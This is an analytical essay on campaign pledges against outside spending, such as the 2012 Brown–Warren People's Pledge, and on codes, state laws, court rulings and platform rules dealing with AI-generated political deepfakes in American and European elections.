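*Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman, 2014) reprints the page-and-a-half pledge between the Brown and Warren campaigns. Sitaraman worked for Warren's campaign while it was drafting the text. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online ad that supported Brown or attacked Warren, Brown's campaign had to pay half the cost of the ad buy to a charity that Warren chose. The campaign had three days to pay after learning who had bought the ad and for how much. Warren's campaign accepted the same terms. The pledge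 treated party committees as outside groups, but it did not cover mail, recorded phone calls or volunteer work. It also left both candidates free to attack each other.

The two candidates told outside groups in a letter that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help," according to GBH (2012), a Boston public broadcaster.

Two groups, both apparently unaware of the pledge, ran ads for Brown anyway. In early March a small political action committee bought online ads, and Brown's campaign paid $327. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, ran ads supporting his position on oil taxes. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge did not cover ads about issues, which was probably a misreading. After Warren's campaign complained, Brown's campaign paid almost $35,000 and agreed to count such ads in future.

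In August a bankers' super PAC considered attacking Warren, then stayed out after she wrote to it about the pledge. In September Crossroads GPS found a gap in the pledge and paid for recorded phone calls against her. Warren did not ask Brown to pay for the calls.

Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on political money, compared the race with three other expensive Senate races that year. The Valley Advocate reported that outside groups accounted for 9 percent of spending in Massachusetts, 47 percent in Ohio, 62 percent in Virginia and 64 percent in Wisconsin. About 36 percent of television ads in Massachusetts were negative, compared with an average of 84 percent in the other three states.

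An advocate of the pledge chose those comparisons, and Massachusetts may have differed from the other states in ways unrelated to the pledge. The timing is better evidence, because outside groups had been advertising heavily and stopped when the candidates signed.

The absence of outside ads can't alone explain the difference in tone. In the other three states, outside groups accounted for an average of 58 percent of spending, and 97 percent of their ads were negative. If their share of the ads was roughly the same as their share of spending, about two-thirds of the candidates' own ads must have been negative to bring the total to 84 percent. Brown and Warren were therefore much gentler with each other than the candidates in those states, although the pledge didn't require it. Perhaps each had fewer attacks to answer. Brown was also running as an independent-minded moderate, which may have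 discouraged him from attacking.

### Why both sides kept it

The financial penalty alone was probably too small to keep outside groups away. Sitaraman gives the example of a candidate with $2 million for television whose allies spend another $1 million. The candidate pays a $500,000 penalty and has $1.5 million left, so voters see $2.5 million of ads that help the candidate, more than if the allies had stayed out. A penalty equal to the full cost of the allies' ads would remove that gain.

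The prospect of bad publicity supplied the rest of the deterrent. A candidate who refused to pay would be breaking a promise only months old, which reporters had read and the opponent would be eager to point out. Outside groups also knew that a campaign can usually spend a dollar more effectively than they can, because the law restricts how closely they may coordinate with it. In a close race, they had little reason to cost their candidate money and create a week of embarrassing stories.

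In game theory, restraint usually depends on rivals expecting to meet again. Brown and Warren had no such expectation, but the pledge could still work because breaking it would have hurt them in the same race.

The pledge was never tested with a large penalty. The two penalties totaled about $35,000 in a race that cost $77 million. Sitaraman thinks a candidate might well refuse to pay a penalty large enough to bankrupt the campaign.

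An earlier agreement in the same state collapsed weeks before the election, when each candidate accused the other of cheating. In 1996 Senator John Kerry and his challenger, Governor William Weld, had each agreed to spend no more than $6.9 million, including at most $5 million on advertising. Outside groups' spending counted toward these limits. Under the People's Pledge, Brown could dispute a penalty, pay it and keep the agreement in place. Kerry and Weld had set no penalty, so they had no agreed response to a breach short of abandoning the deal. Their deal was also more open to dispute because a spending total is easier to argue about than a single ad.

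### Why few races copied it

Wachob (2015), in *The People's Pledge Gimmick*, found that candidates had proposed dozens of similar pledges since 2012, but Brown and Warren were still the only opponents in a congressional general election who had both agreed to one. Wachob wrote for a group that opposes limits on political spending, but supporters of the pledge had also struggled to persuade candidates to sign.

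The main obstacle to a pledge is that both candidates must expect to gain from signing it. Brown, a Republican in a Democratic state, had reason to fear liberal groups, and Warren, a critic of Wall Street, had reason to fear its money, so each could believe that the other would get more outside help. When both candidates know which of them has the richer allies, that candidate can be expected to refuse.

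Brown's defeat may also have discouraged Republicans from signing pledges. Gabriel Gomez, the Republican candidate in the 2013 special election for the state's other Senate seat, turned one down, and GBH (2013) suggested that signing a pledge might have cost Brown his seat. That is far from certain, since Brown lost by more than seven points. But he seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because he would not discuss a pledge with Jeanne Shaheen when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*.

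Candidates have agreed to pledges more easily in primaries, but these pledges are harder to design because when a group attacks one of five candidates, it is unclear which of the other four should pay. Five Democrats in a 2013 Massachusetts House primary decided that a candidate the group had endorsed would pay. If the group had endorsed no one, the other four only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours, which would hardly deter anyone. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) describes a pledge in Rhode Island's 2014 race for governor, in which three Democrats agreed that the candidate an ad helped would pay its full cost, or that two would split the cost if it helped them both.

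The idea returned in 2026, when super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries and by pro-Israel donors were spending heavily in Democratic primaries. Brad Lander, who was challenging Representative Dan Goldman in New York City, offered him a version with higher penalties: 50 percent of the cost of ads from ordinary political action committees and 75 percent for super PACs with undisclosed donors. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Goldman refused and instead proposed that both men stop all negative messaging and publicly denounce super PAC spending. Unlike Lander's offer, Goldman's covered the candidates' own attacks, but it had no financial penalty.

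### Codes without penalties

Most American campaign codes have looked more like Goldman's offer than Lander's. In 1954 a private group, the Fair Campaign Practices Committee, began asking candidates to sign a short code against smears and appeals to prejudice. The committee took complaints and publicized them, but it could not punish anyone. California has had a similar code since the 1980s. Election officials give it to candidates who file to run. Signing is voluntary, and the public can inspect the signed forms.

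Nobody seems to have shown that either code changed how candidates behaved. Comparing signers with non-signers would not show this, because candidates who already meant to run clean campaigns are the most likely to sign. Counting complaints would not help much either. A rise could mean that candidates were behaving worse, or that more of them had learned that complaints get news coverage.

A code without a penalty can still be useful if it gives critics a specific rule to cite. But the older codes condemn conduct such as defamation and dishonesty in general terms, so a candidate can usually deny having done either.

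### Pledges on AI

In May 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive deepfakes in campaigns and declared them a violation of its code of ethics. This was notable because the association's members could make money from them. But the statement binds only those members, not the candidates or groups that hire them, and a campaign can make a deepfake without a consultant. The statement did not prevent the ads of 2025 and 2026.

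Several Swiss parties, including the Greens and the Social Democrats, went further before their country's federal election that October. They promised to disclose their use of AI and not to use it to attack opponents. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, did not join. Shortly before the vote, one of its legislators, Andreas Glarner, posted a deepfake of Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament. She went to court, which ordered him to remove it. The pledge didn't bind Glarner, but the parties that had made it didn't abandon it to retaliate.

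For the European Parliament election of June 2024, European political parties, which are alliances of national parties, signed a code of conduct promising to label AI-generated content and not to use it to deceive voters. But national parties do most of the campaigning, and the code set no penalty. AI Forensics, a research group, later found that French far-right parties had posted dozens of AI images without labels.

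The German agreement for the February 2025 election is more precise. Six parties signed it in December 2024: the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left. The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024) reports that the BSW, a newer left-wing populist party, refused to sign and that the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was not involved. The AfD could hardly have joined, because the agreement rules out any cooperation with it.

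The SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024) contains two rules on synthetic media. Parties must give any AI-generated image, video or sound an unmissable label that cannot be separated from the content. They also must not use deepfakes to make competitors appear to say things they did not say. If a party thinks another has broken a rule, their managers are to resolve the matter between them, and the agreement sets no penalty.

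The American ads show a gap in the second rule. The Senate Republicans' video of Chuck Schumer used words he really had said, so it might have been allowed with a prominent enough label. A deepfake of a rival silently doing something disgraceful might also be allowed, although the agreement's general ban on deliberate falsehoods could prohibit it.

*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) examined what German parties and their youth wings posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the vote. The AfD used AI-generated images significantly more than the other parties. Most of these images looked like photographs, and many had no clear label. This fits the idea that the agreement restrained those who signed it, but the AfD might have stood out without any agreement. The study counted only images that AI had generated from scratch, so it offers little evidence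 about deepfakes of rival politicians.

German parties had published their own commitments before the 2021 federal election and the 2024 European election, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The 2025 agreement built on this practice, which may have made it easier to sign.

Vienna's agreement for its 2025 city election is stricter. The text, published by the liberal party NEOS (2025), forbids parties from making or spreading AI-generated material that is false, misleading or demeaning, such as deepfakes of candidates. A party that suspects a breach can take it to a panel with one representative from each signatory. Parties must also use any legal means and party rules available to get supporters to remove or tone down offending posts. But the panel has no stated power to impose penalties, and its members would be judging their own rivals.

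No opposing candidates in the United States appear to have signed a comparable pledge on deepfakes in 2025 or 2026. Lander's version of the People's Pledge would have covered an outside group's AI ad like any other ad, but not a deepfake that a candidate's own campaign posted.

### Five features of a pledge that holds

These agreements differ in five features that seem to affect whether a pledge holds: whether everyone can recognize a breach, whether the pledge binds both main rivals, whether it covers outside groups, whether a breach triggers an automatic penalty, and whether the two sides can return to the pledge after a breach.

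| Agreement | Recognizable breach | Main rivals bound | Outside groups | Automatic cost | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry and Weld, 1996 | No, the two sides disputed the totals | Yes | Counted towards each limit | None | None |
| People's Pledge, 2012 | Mostly, because stations keep public records of ad buys | Yes | Covered on air and online | Half the cost of the ad buy | Pay and carry on |
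| Germany, 2025 | Mostly, for invented words and missing labels | Six parties, but not the AfD, which came second | Parties may not use others' false claims | None | Talks between party managers |
| Vienna, 2025 | Less so, since "demeaning" is a matter of opinion | Any party that signs | Parties must try to restrain supporters | None | Complaint to a panel |

The Swiss and European codes and the consultants' statement also have no automatic penalty for violations, and none of them bound both sides of a contest the way the People's Pledge did.

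One success is not enough to show which features are essential. The comparison with Kerry and Weld suggests that an automatic penalty and a way to restore the agreement after a breach matter, since their agreement also bound both rivals and took account of outside groups. But their agreement also limited the candidates' own spending, which made it harder to keep.

Letting a campaign make amends for a breach may matter most when the two sides might otherwise keep retaliating. Once Brown had paid the penalty for the oil industry's ads, Warren had no grievance left to retaliate over. The payment also showed that his campaign accepted the rule, so she had less reason to suspect that he was behind the ads. In game theory, a side can also end a cycle of retaliation by accepting punishment for its own mistake.

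The People's Pledge would need a different penalty to cover deepfakes. Its penalty is half the cost of the ad buy, which would be zero for a deepfake posted online without buying advertising time. Two candidates could instead agree on a fixed payment, such as $100,000 for each deepfake, or half the cost of the ad buy if that is more. They would also need a short definition of what is banned. A ban on any realistic synthetic image of the opponent would be easy to apply, because nobody would have to decide whether the words were accurate or the label was large enough, but it would also forbid some harmless uses.

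Anonymous fakes would be harder to handle. The People's Pledge was already open to "sham ads", which seem to help a candidate but actually hurt that candidate, who then has to pay for them. Wachob cites a related trick from Arizona in 2008, when the state gave candidates extra money if outside groups helped their opponents. A gay rights group sent an email "supporting" a social conservative, which angered that candidate's voters and brought the opponent extra funds. With deepfakes, a hostile group could post a crude fake of one candidate to make the other pay for it. The pledge could require payment only when the sponsor is known, and otherwise require a prompt public disavowal.

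Even a well-designed pledge needs both candidates to be willing to sign it. Shuham reports that Republicans accounted for 88 percent of the $137 million that Wesleyan researchers had counted by mid-October 2026. A Republican with that advantage had little reason to give it up. Pledges are more likely where each candidate fears the other's deepfakes, as in a primary between two campaigns that already use AI.

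### Restraint without an agreement

Most Democratic campaigns chose a different policy in 2026 and held back regardless of what their opponents did. A party can adopt such a policy at once, without negotiating or arguing over what counts as a breach. It can also campaign on the contrast. Democratic strategists told Shuham they thought voters' worries about living costs, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage Republicans gained from synthetic video. Karthik Ganapathy, whose political action committee wants limits on AI, said that many Americans feel they are on the losing side of the technology.

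However, the policy gives the other side no reason to stop. A Republican who expects Democrats to abstain anyway gains nothing by signing a pledge with them. Democrats might get better terms by offering to keep abstaining only if their opponents did too. But then they would have to be willing to use deepfakes, and could no longer claim to be acting on principle.

In 2026, Troy Jackson, a Democratic candidate for governor of Maine, urged his primary opponents to sign the People's Pledge but was not willing to give up outside money alone, Central Maine reports. Larry Cohen, the former union president behind the pledge's revival, worries about that approach. He calls the creation of progressive super PACs "one step forward, three steps back" because they legitimize the tool he wants to get rid of. In a North Carolina House primary that March, a new super PAC spent more than $1 million to help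 the progressive Nida Allam against an incumbent with millions in outside support. Allam lost by one point. Cohen's objection would apply equally to Democrats who answered deepfakes with their own, though candidates who lose narrowly may wish their allies had done more.

Restraint also depends on allies. The American Prospect reports that Denise Powell, a candidate for Congress in Nebraska, rejected the support of a pro-Israel political action committee, which then moved its ad buy to another organization. A Democrat who condemns deepfakes could similarly look like a hypocrite if a friendly super PAC made one, even if the candidate had no part in it.

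The greatest risk is that restraint may not win votes. Experiments have found little sign that voters punish a party for using deepfakes, so the reward Democrats are relying on may be small. If they lose a few close races and blame deepfakes, they could quickly drop the policy, because they haven't promised anyone outside the party that they will keep it.

### Objections to pledges

Critics say that pledges favour front-runners, and Sitaraman partly agrees. A candidate who is comfortably ahead can offer one at little risk. The weaker candidate must then either give up outside help they may need or get bad press for refusing. Wachob adds that some candidates have announced their offers in debates or on social media, which suggests they wanted the publicity more than the agreement.

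The objection has less force against a pledge on deepfakes, which would rule out only one kind of ad and would not restrict a trailing candidate's money or allies. The pledge could still hurt that candidate more than the leader, since candidates who are behind have more reason to attack and AI lets a poor campaign afford a striking attack ad. But the trailing candidate could also use AI to make cheap ads that do not fake anyone.

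Others object that pledges restrain only scrupulous campaigns. In Switzerland and Germany, the parties most willing to use provocative AI images were not part of the agreements. A candidate who proposes a pledge can at least draw attention to an opponent's refusal to sign, as Lander tried to do with Goldman. An automatic penalty also works on candidates who care only about their reputation. Brown paid the larger penalty even though he argued that he did not owe it. Neither approach helps against a politician whose supporters enjoy the outrage.

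A party could go further and penalize candidates who refuse to sign. Some large Democratic donors have suggested they may stop giving to candidates who reject the People's Pledge. In August 2025 the Democratic National Committee resolved to remove unlimited corporate and undisclosed money from its 2028 presidential primaries. It could also resolve to remove deepfakes of fellow Democrats from its primaries, though this would not address deepfakes in general elections.

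The last objection is that pledges suppress speech voters ought to hear. Wachob argues that the People's Pledge gives candidates a monopoly over what voters learn about them, and points to research showing that political ads make voters better informed. Sitaraman replies that outside groups remain free to advertise and only have to weigh the harm to the candidate they support. This reply is not fully convincing, because the penalty is meant to stop those groups from advertising.

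Voters would lose less from a pledge on deepfakes, because a campaign could still make the same accusation with real footage or in plain words. Satire is at more risk. Vienna's agreement requires parties to keep a respectful tone even in satire, which would rule out a good deal of it. The German parties promised not to demean each other personally, but their rule on deepfakes covers only invented statements. An American pledge could exempt drawings and obvious cartoons, which would allow Gavin Newsom's parodies of Trump. The exemption would also encourage campaigns to make their deepfakes just cartoonish enough to qualify.

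## Laws, disclosure rules and their enforcement

Most American states now have a law on election deepfakes, but these laws seem to have done little to restrain campaigns in 2026. Many apply only in the last months before a vote, most allow any deepfake that carries a label, and federal judges have ruled against laws in California, Hawaii and Montana.

In October 2026 Solender counted four states that prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some kind of disclosure. If that count includes laws that judges have blocked, fewer than 31 states can enforce theirs. No federal law deals specifically with AI-generated political ads. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* lists 26 such state laws enacted between 2019 and 2025, 16 of them in 2024. Maryland became the 30th state to pass one, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across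 US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

### What a typical law covers

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes, described in the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), has most of the features common to such laws. It defines a deepfake as material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct that never happened. Anyone who distributes one commits a crime if they know or reasonably should know that it is fake, the person shown has not consented, and they intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The ban applies only at certain times, such as the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts. A state or local candidate who violates it forfeits the nomination or office.

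Disclosure laws usually cover similar material but allow it if it is labeled. Many apply only to "materially deceptive" content. Oregon's test is whether viewers would get a materially different impression from the altered version than from the original. It is hard to apply to the Senate Republicans' video of Chuck Schumer, because no original recording existed. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes another approach, in which people own rights in their likeness and voice. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate can sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a copied trademark.

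Of the 26 laws passed by 2025, ten apply all year. The rest apply only for a set period before an election, which ranges from 30 days in Texas to about nine months in Hawaii and is most commonly 90 days.

Penalties vary even more. Mississippi allows up to five years in prison, while Utah and Wisconsin fine violators up to $1,000 per violation. The 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October cost an average of about $620,000 to run, so a $1,000 fine would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost. Colorado's fine is at least 10 percent of what the sponsor paid to advertise the deepfake, or at least about $62,000 for an ad with that average cost. That is more than a nuisance, but much less than the half of an ad's cost that Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed to pay under the People's Pledge.

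A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and have it distributed within 30 days of an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, calls it one of the country's strictest, but the time limit excludes videos released earlier in a campaign. Senate Republicans posted the Talarico deepfake on 11 March, 76 days before the primary runoff and almost eight months before the general election. The six ads from Citizens for Sanity came out in June, also well before the 30-day window for the general election opened on 4 October. Even inside the window, a sponsor could point to an "AI GENERATED" notice, however small, as evidence that it did not intend to deceive anyone.

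Limiting the law to a short window before an election makes some sense, because retaliation deters least near the end of a race and a legal penalty is most useful then. But if campaigns spend the spring and summer legally publishing fakes of each other, they may already expect fakes by the time the law applies.

### Do candidates under these laws use less AI?

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* tested whether the laws are associated with less AI in candidates' websites, emails and posts. In a first comparison, adjusted for party, funding and other differences, candidates in states with a disclosure law scored about 6 percent higher for AI use than candidates in states with no law, and those in states with a ban scored about 15 percent higher.

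States where campaigns use more AI may be more likely to pass a law. The researchers therefore also compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes that affected all states in a given year.

| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
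| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The researchers measured differences on a transformed version of their AI score. They found no overall association between the laws and AI content, modestly less AI content among federal candidates, and no detectable difference in state or municipal races. The state estimate is only slightly smaller than the federal one but less certain, so the laws may not affect the two groups differently. The municipal sample had only 144 candidates, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect there.

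The researchers caution that these results do not show that the laws caused anything. The federal result is especially fragile because almost all the federal candidates ran on the same day in November 2024. The data include only nine special elections for the US House from 2023 and 2025, so there are few chances to compare federal candidates in the same state before and after its law. Even if the laws had no effect, three separate tests, one for each level of office, would have about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one result like this by luck.

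A larger problem is that most of the laws target deceptive deepfakes, while the study counted AI text and images of every kind and left out video. A law could have stopped every deepfake video in a state without changing the study's scores.

### Complaints and prosecutions

Candidates and officials have seldom used these laws, so it is often unclear which ads the laws cover. Axios reports that New York Democrats filed a complaint with election officials accusing Bruce Blakeman's campaign of omitting the label required on "materially deceptive" content from an AI ad. New York's law also lets a candidate sue for damages, but a trial would almost certainly have come after the election. A complaint may still reduce tit-for-tat, because it gives the target a public response other than a deepfake. Jon Ossoff did not have that option in Georgia, where the law did not require a super PAC to disclose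 that it had used AI to make its ads about him.

Montana law requires a disclaimer on negative political ads with AI-generated content. In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that law, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the judge found the law likely unconstitutional.

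The best-known American penalty for a political deepfake was imposed under telephone law. In January 2024 a robocall used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The consultant behind it, Steve Kramer, had been working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination. Phillips's campaign said it had not known about the call. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phones and broadcasting, fined Kramer $6 million that September. The fine was large enough to frighten other consultants, but it came eight months after the primary. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

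### The free-speech case against the laws

Gould thought that a law against candidates' lies would probably violate the First Amendment, and several judges have taken a similar view of deepfake laws. The leading case concerns a mock ad that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws against election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes.

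One of the laws, AB 2839, covered altered audio or video that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Almost anyone who received such material could sue, even over a repost. Parodists could avoid liability by adding a notice, but the required notice would often have filled the screen.

Judge John Mendez suspended the law fifteen days after Newsom signed it and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, he accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. But under strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict political speech because of its content, a state must also use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez found that California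 had not.

Satire was the most obvious problem, because a parody has to resemble its target and a ban on realistic imitation therefore covers much of it. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke." He also considered the law viewpoint discrimination, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.

His second objection was that the state had not shown that answering false speech with more speech would fail. A target can publish the real footage, and fact-checkers or other users can flag the fake. California could also have funded public education or banned only lies about when and how to vote. Candidates defamed by a deepfake can already sue. The state argued that deepfakes spread too fast for any of this to work, but Mendez thought it had offered no substantial evidence for this.

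Hawaii lost for similar reasons in January 2026. Its law banned the reckless distribution of deceptive media in political ads unless a large disclaimer stayed on screen throughout. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's opinion at length. The state's expert agreed that teaching people media skills would make them less likely to believe deepfakes, but objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The expert for the challengers, who included the satirical site The Babylon Bee, argued that written lies can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread, which, if true, makes a special rule for video hard to justify.

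Park also worried that the officials enforcing the law could use it against their opponents. Officials did not have to prove that a video had harmed anyone, only that it created a risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. Almost any effective political ad is meant to change votes, so officials would have had wide discretion over whom to pursue.

This is the strongest argument against the laws, and the California case supports it. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, condemned a parody of his party's presidential nominee and then signed a law that could have applied to it. He now posts AI parodies of Donald Trump, so he would have reason to fear a similar law enforced by Republicans.

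The judges' faith in counter-speech is less convincing. Public Citizen's *Tracker* warns that someone could release a deepfake days or hours before a vote, leaving no time to debunk it. Even fact-checks that reach viewers may not fully repair the damage, as in the Pelosi and Buma experiments. James Talarico could afford television ads to answer the deepfakes of him, but a candidate for a county office probably could not. However, neither law was limited to the last few days, when counter-speech is least likely to work. California's applied for 120 days before an election and Hawaii's for about nine months.

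*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes both defeats to the lack of an exemption for satire, but both judges also found the laws vague and thought the states had less restrictive options. So an exemption alone would probably not save a similar law.

A narrower law might require a modest label only on paid ads from campaigns and political committees. Federal law already makes these sponsors say who paid for an ad, and the Supreme Court upheld such rules in 2010. But Mendez thought that even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels political speech. The Montana case is even less encouraging for such a law, because the challenger there was a political committee rather than a comedian.

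### Where the cases stand

| Law | Ruling | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, deceptive election media | Struck down, August 2025 | The judge barred the state from enforcing it |
| California AB 2655, removal by platforms | Struck down, August 2025 | State appealed in September 2025; plaintiffs filed their brief in March 2026 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down, January 2026 | None reported |
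| Minnesota's ban | Appeals court refused to suspend it, February 2026 | Plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case in March 2026 |
| Montana's disclaimer law | Likely unconstitutional, September 2026 | None reported |

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Judge Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute summarizes arguments from the plaintiffs' appeal brief, all of which concern AB 2655 rather than AB 2839.

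Minnesota's ban survived on procedural grounds, and the Eighth Circuit did not decide whether it is constitutional. Kohls challenged the ban with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. The court held that Kohls had no standing to sue because a reasonable person would not mistake a video labelled as parody for a record of real events. Franson had standing, but she had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction and had voted for the law. The plaintiffs' petition for a rehearing appears in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

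This reading makes the ban much milder than it looks, because a clear parody label may be enough to avoid it. The case also shows why labels matter, since there was evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator both found the Harris video realistic.

Musk's company X has separately challenged the Minnesota law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected X's Section 230 argument but did not rule on its First Amendment claim. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a state may ban election deepfakes or require labels on them, so the district court rulings could still be overturned.

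In *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, Balderree (August 2026) proposed that Utah ban realistic, non-consensual deepfakes for 45 days before a convention, primary or general election. The ban would replace a labeling rule and would be harder to defend in court.

### Federal agencies and Congress

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has taken a narrow view of its powers. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule on AI and instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ban prohibits candidates from posing as a rival's campaign to damage that rival, and anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. The NRSC put its own logo on its deepfake of Talarico, so it was not pretending that the ad came from him. The FEC also had too few commissioners to penalize anyone when the NRSC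 posted its Schumer video in October 2025.

The *AI Ads Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 27 July, would write much the same clarification into law. According to its statement of purpose, the existing ban would expressly include misrepresentation through AI-generated content. The ban would then clearly cover a faked message that appears to come from a rival's campaign, but probably not an attack ad that names its real sponsor.

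Representative Shontel Brown's bill of October 2026 addresses the problem more directly. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports that it would require simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol similar to the copyright sign. A standard symbol would be easier to check than dozens of different state labels. Brown's bill has the same name as a 2024 proposal that Congress did not pass. That proposal would have made campaigns and outside groups disclose their use of AI, according to Kuckuk (2025) in *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI*.

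Democrats will control the House in 2027. Representative Joe Morelle, the top Democrat on the committee that oversees federal elections, said before the midterms that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority. He has his own disclosure bill, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). But the bill would probably need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Republicans also paid for most of the AI ads in 2026, so they may see a labelling law as a restriction on their own side.

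### Television stations and online platforms

Federal law protects candidates' television ads more than anyone else's. Commercial stations must give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime, and a station that runs any candidate's ad may not censor it. The censorship ban stops station owners from deciding what voters hear from candidates. The ban covers even false ads, so the Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are not liable when a candidate's ad defames someone.

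Outside groups have no such protection. A station can refuse a super PAC's ad for almost any reason, and the target can sue the station if it airs a defamatory one. A public figure has to prove that the station knew the ad was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, so the target's lawyers usually send the station a letter explaining what is false. A station that ignores the letter takes a legal risk.

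This could have mattered in 2026. Stations were free to reject ads from outside groups, including most of the September advertising in the Texas Senate race and the super PAC's ad about Ossoff. But Paxton's campaign had a right to air its ad in which an AI-generated Talarico draws on a Bible. If stations became stricter with outside groups, donors might give more to candidates' own campaigns, though federal law limits how much each donor can give.

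Stations have reasons not to use this power. Political ads earn them a lot of money in an election year, and a station that rejected only Republican ads would face accusations of bias even if Republicans had made nearly all the deepfakes. A fixed rule, such as refusing any unlabelled deepfake from an outside group, would be easier to defend. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring stations to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content, but it did not adopt the rule before that year's election.

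Online platforms can set their own rules. Meta makes election advertisers disclose AI-altered content and keeps the ads in a public library, and Google also records whether ads use AI. Instagram automatically labels images made with certain AI tools. But the rules for ads don't cover a deepfake that a campaign posts without paying to advertise it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* checked AI-flagged candidate posts on X and found that the platform had labelled none of them.

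### South Korea's ban

Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic AI-generated video, images and audio from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Before the 90-day period, such material must carry a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $35,000.

The National Election Commission reported 129 breaches in the ban's first three weeks and 388 in the whole run-up to the parliamentary election of April 2024. Officials were therefore looking for and finding deepfakes during the campaign, when removing one could still make a difference. However, the figures do not measure how many deepfakes the ban prevented, because a high count can mean that many people ignored the law or that officials searched harder than before.

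Because South Korea's ban covers labelled deepfakes as well, officials do not have to decide whether a notice is large enough or whether viewers were deceived. But the ban also restricts satire, which South Korea has restricted in other ways too. In February 2024, its communications regulator ordered platforms to block a video that recut a speech by President Yoon Suk Yeol into a mock confession. An American court would almost certainly strike down a ban as broad as South Korea's.

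### Which penalties arrive in time

A penalty that comes after the election can still discourage deepfakes if campaigns expect it. But a super PAC set up for one race may have closed by then, and a winning candidate may consider the fine worth paying. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Tool | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform adds a label or removes a post | Hours or days | The platform decides whether to act |
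| Station drops an outside group's ad | Days | Does not apply to candidates' own ads |
| Court orders an ad off the air | Days or weeks | Judges are reluctant to stop political speech in advance |
| Fine or damages | Months | Usually comes after the vote |
| Criminal conviction | A year or more | Hard to prove, and a jury may acquit |

A station's refusal to air an ad is probably the most useful of these during a campaign. It stops the ad while voters are still deciding and wastes some of the money the group spent making it, and no official has to judge whether the ad is true. Minnesota's penalty of removing a winner from office is far more severe and could deter a candidate who expects to win. But it does not apply to candidates for Congress, and prosecutors might hesitate to overturn an election over a video.

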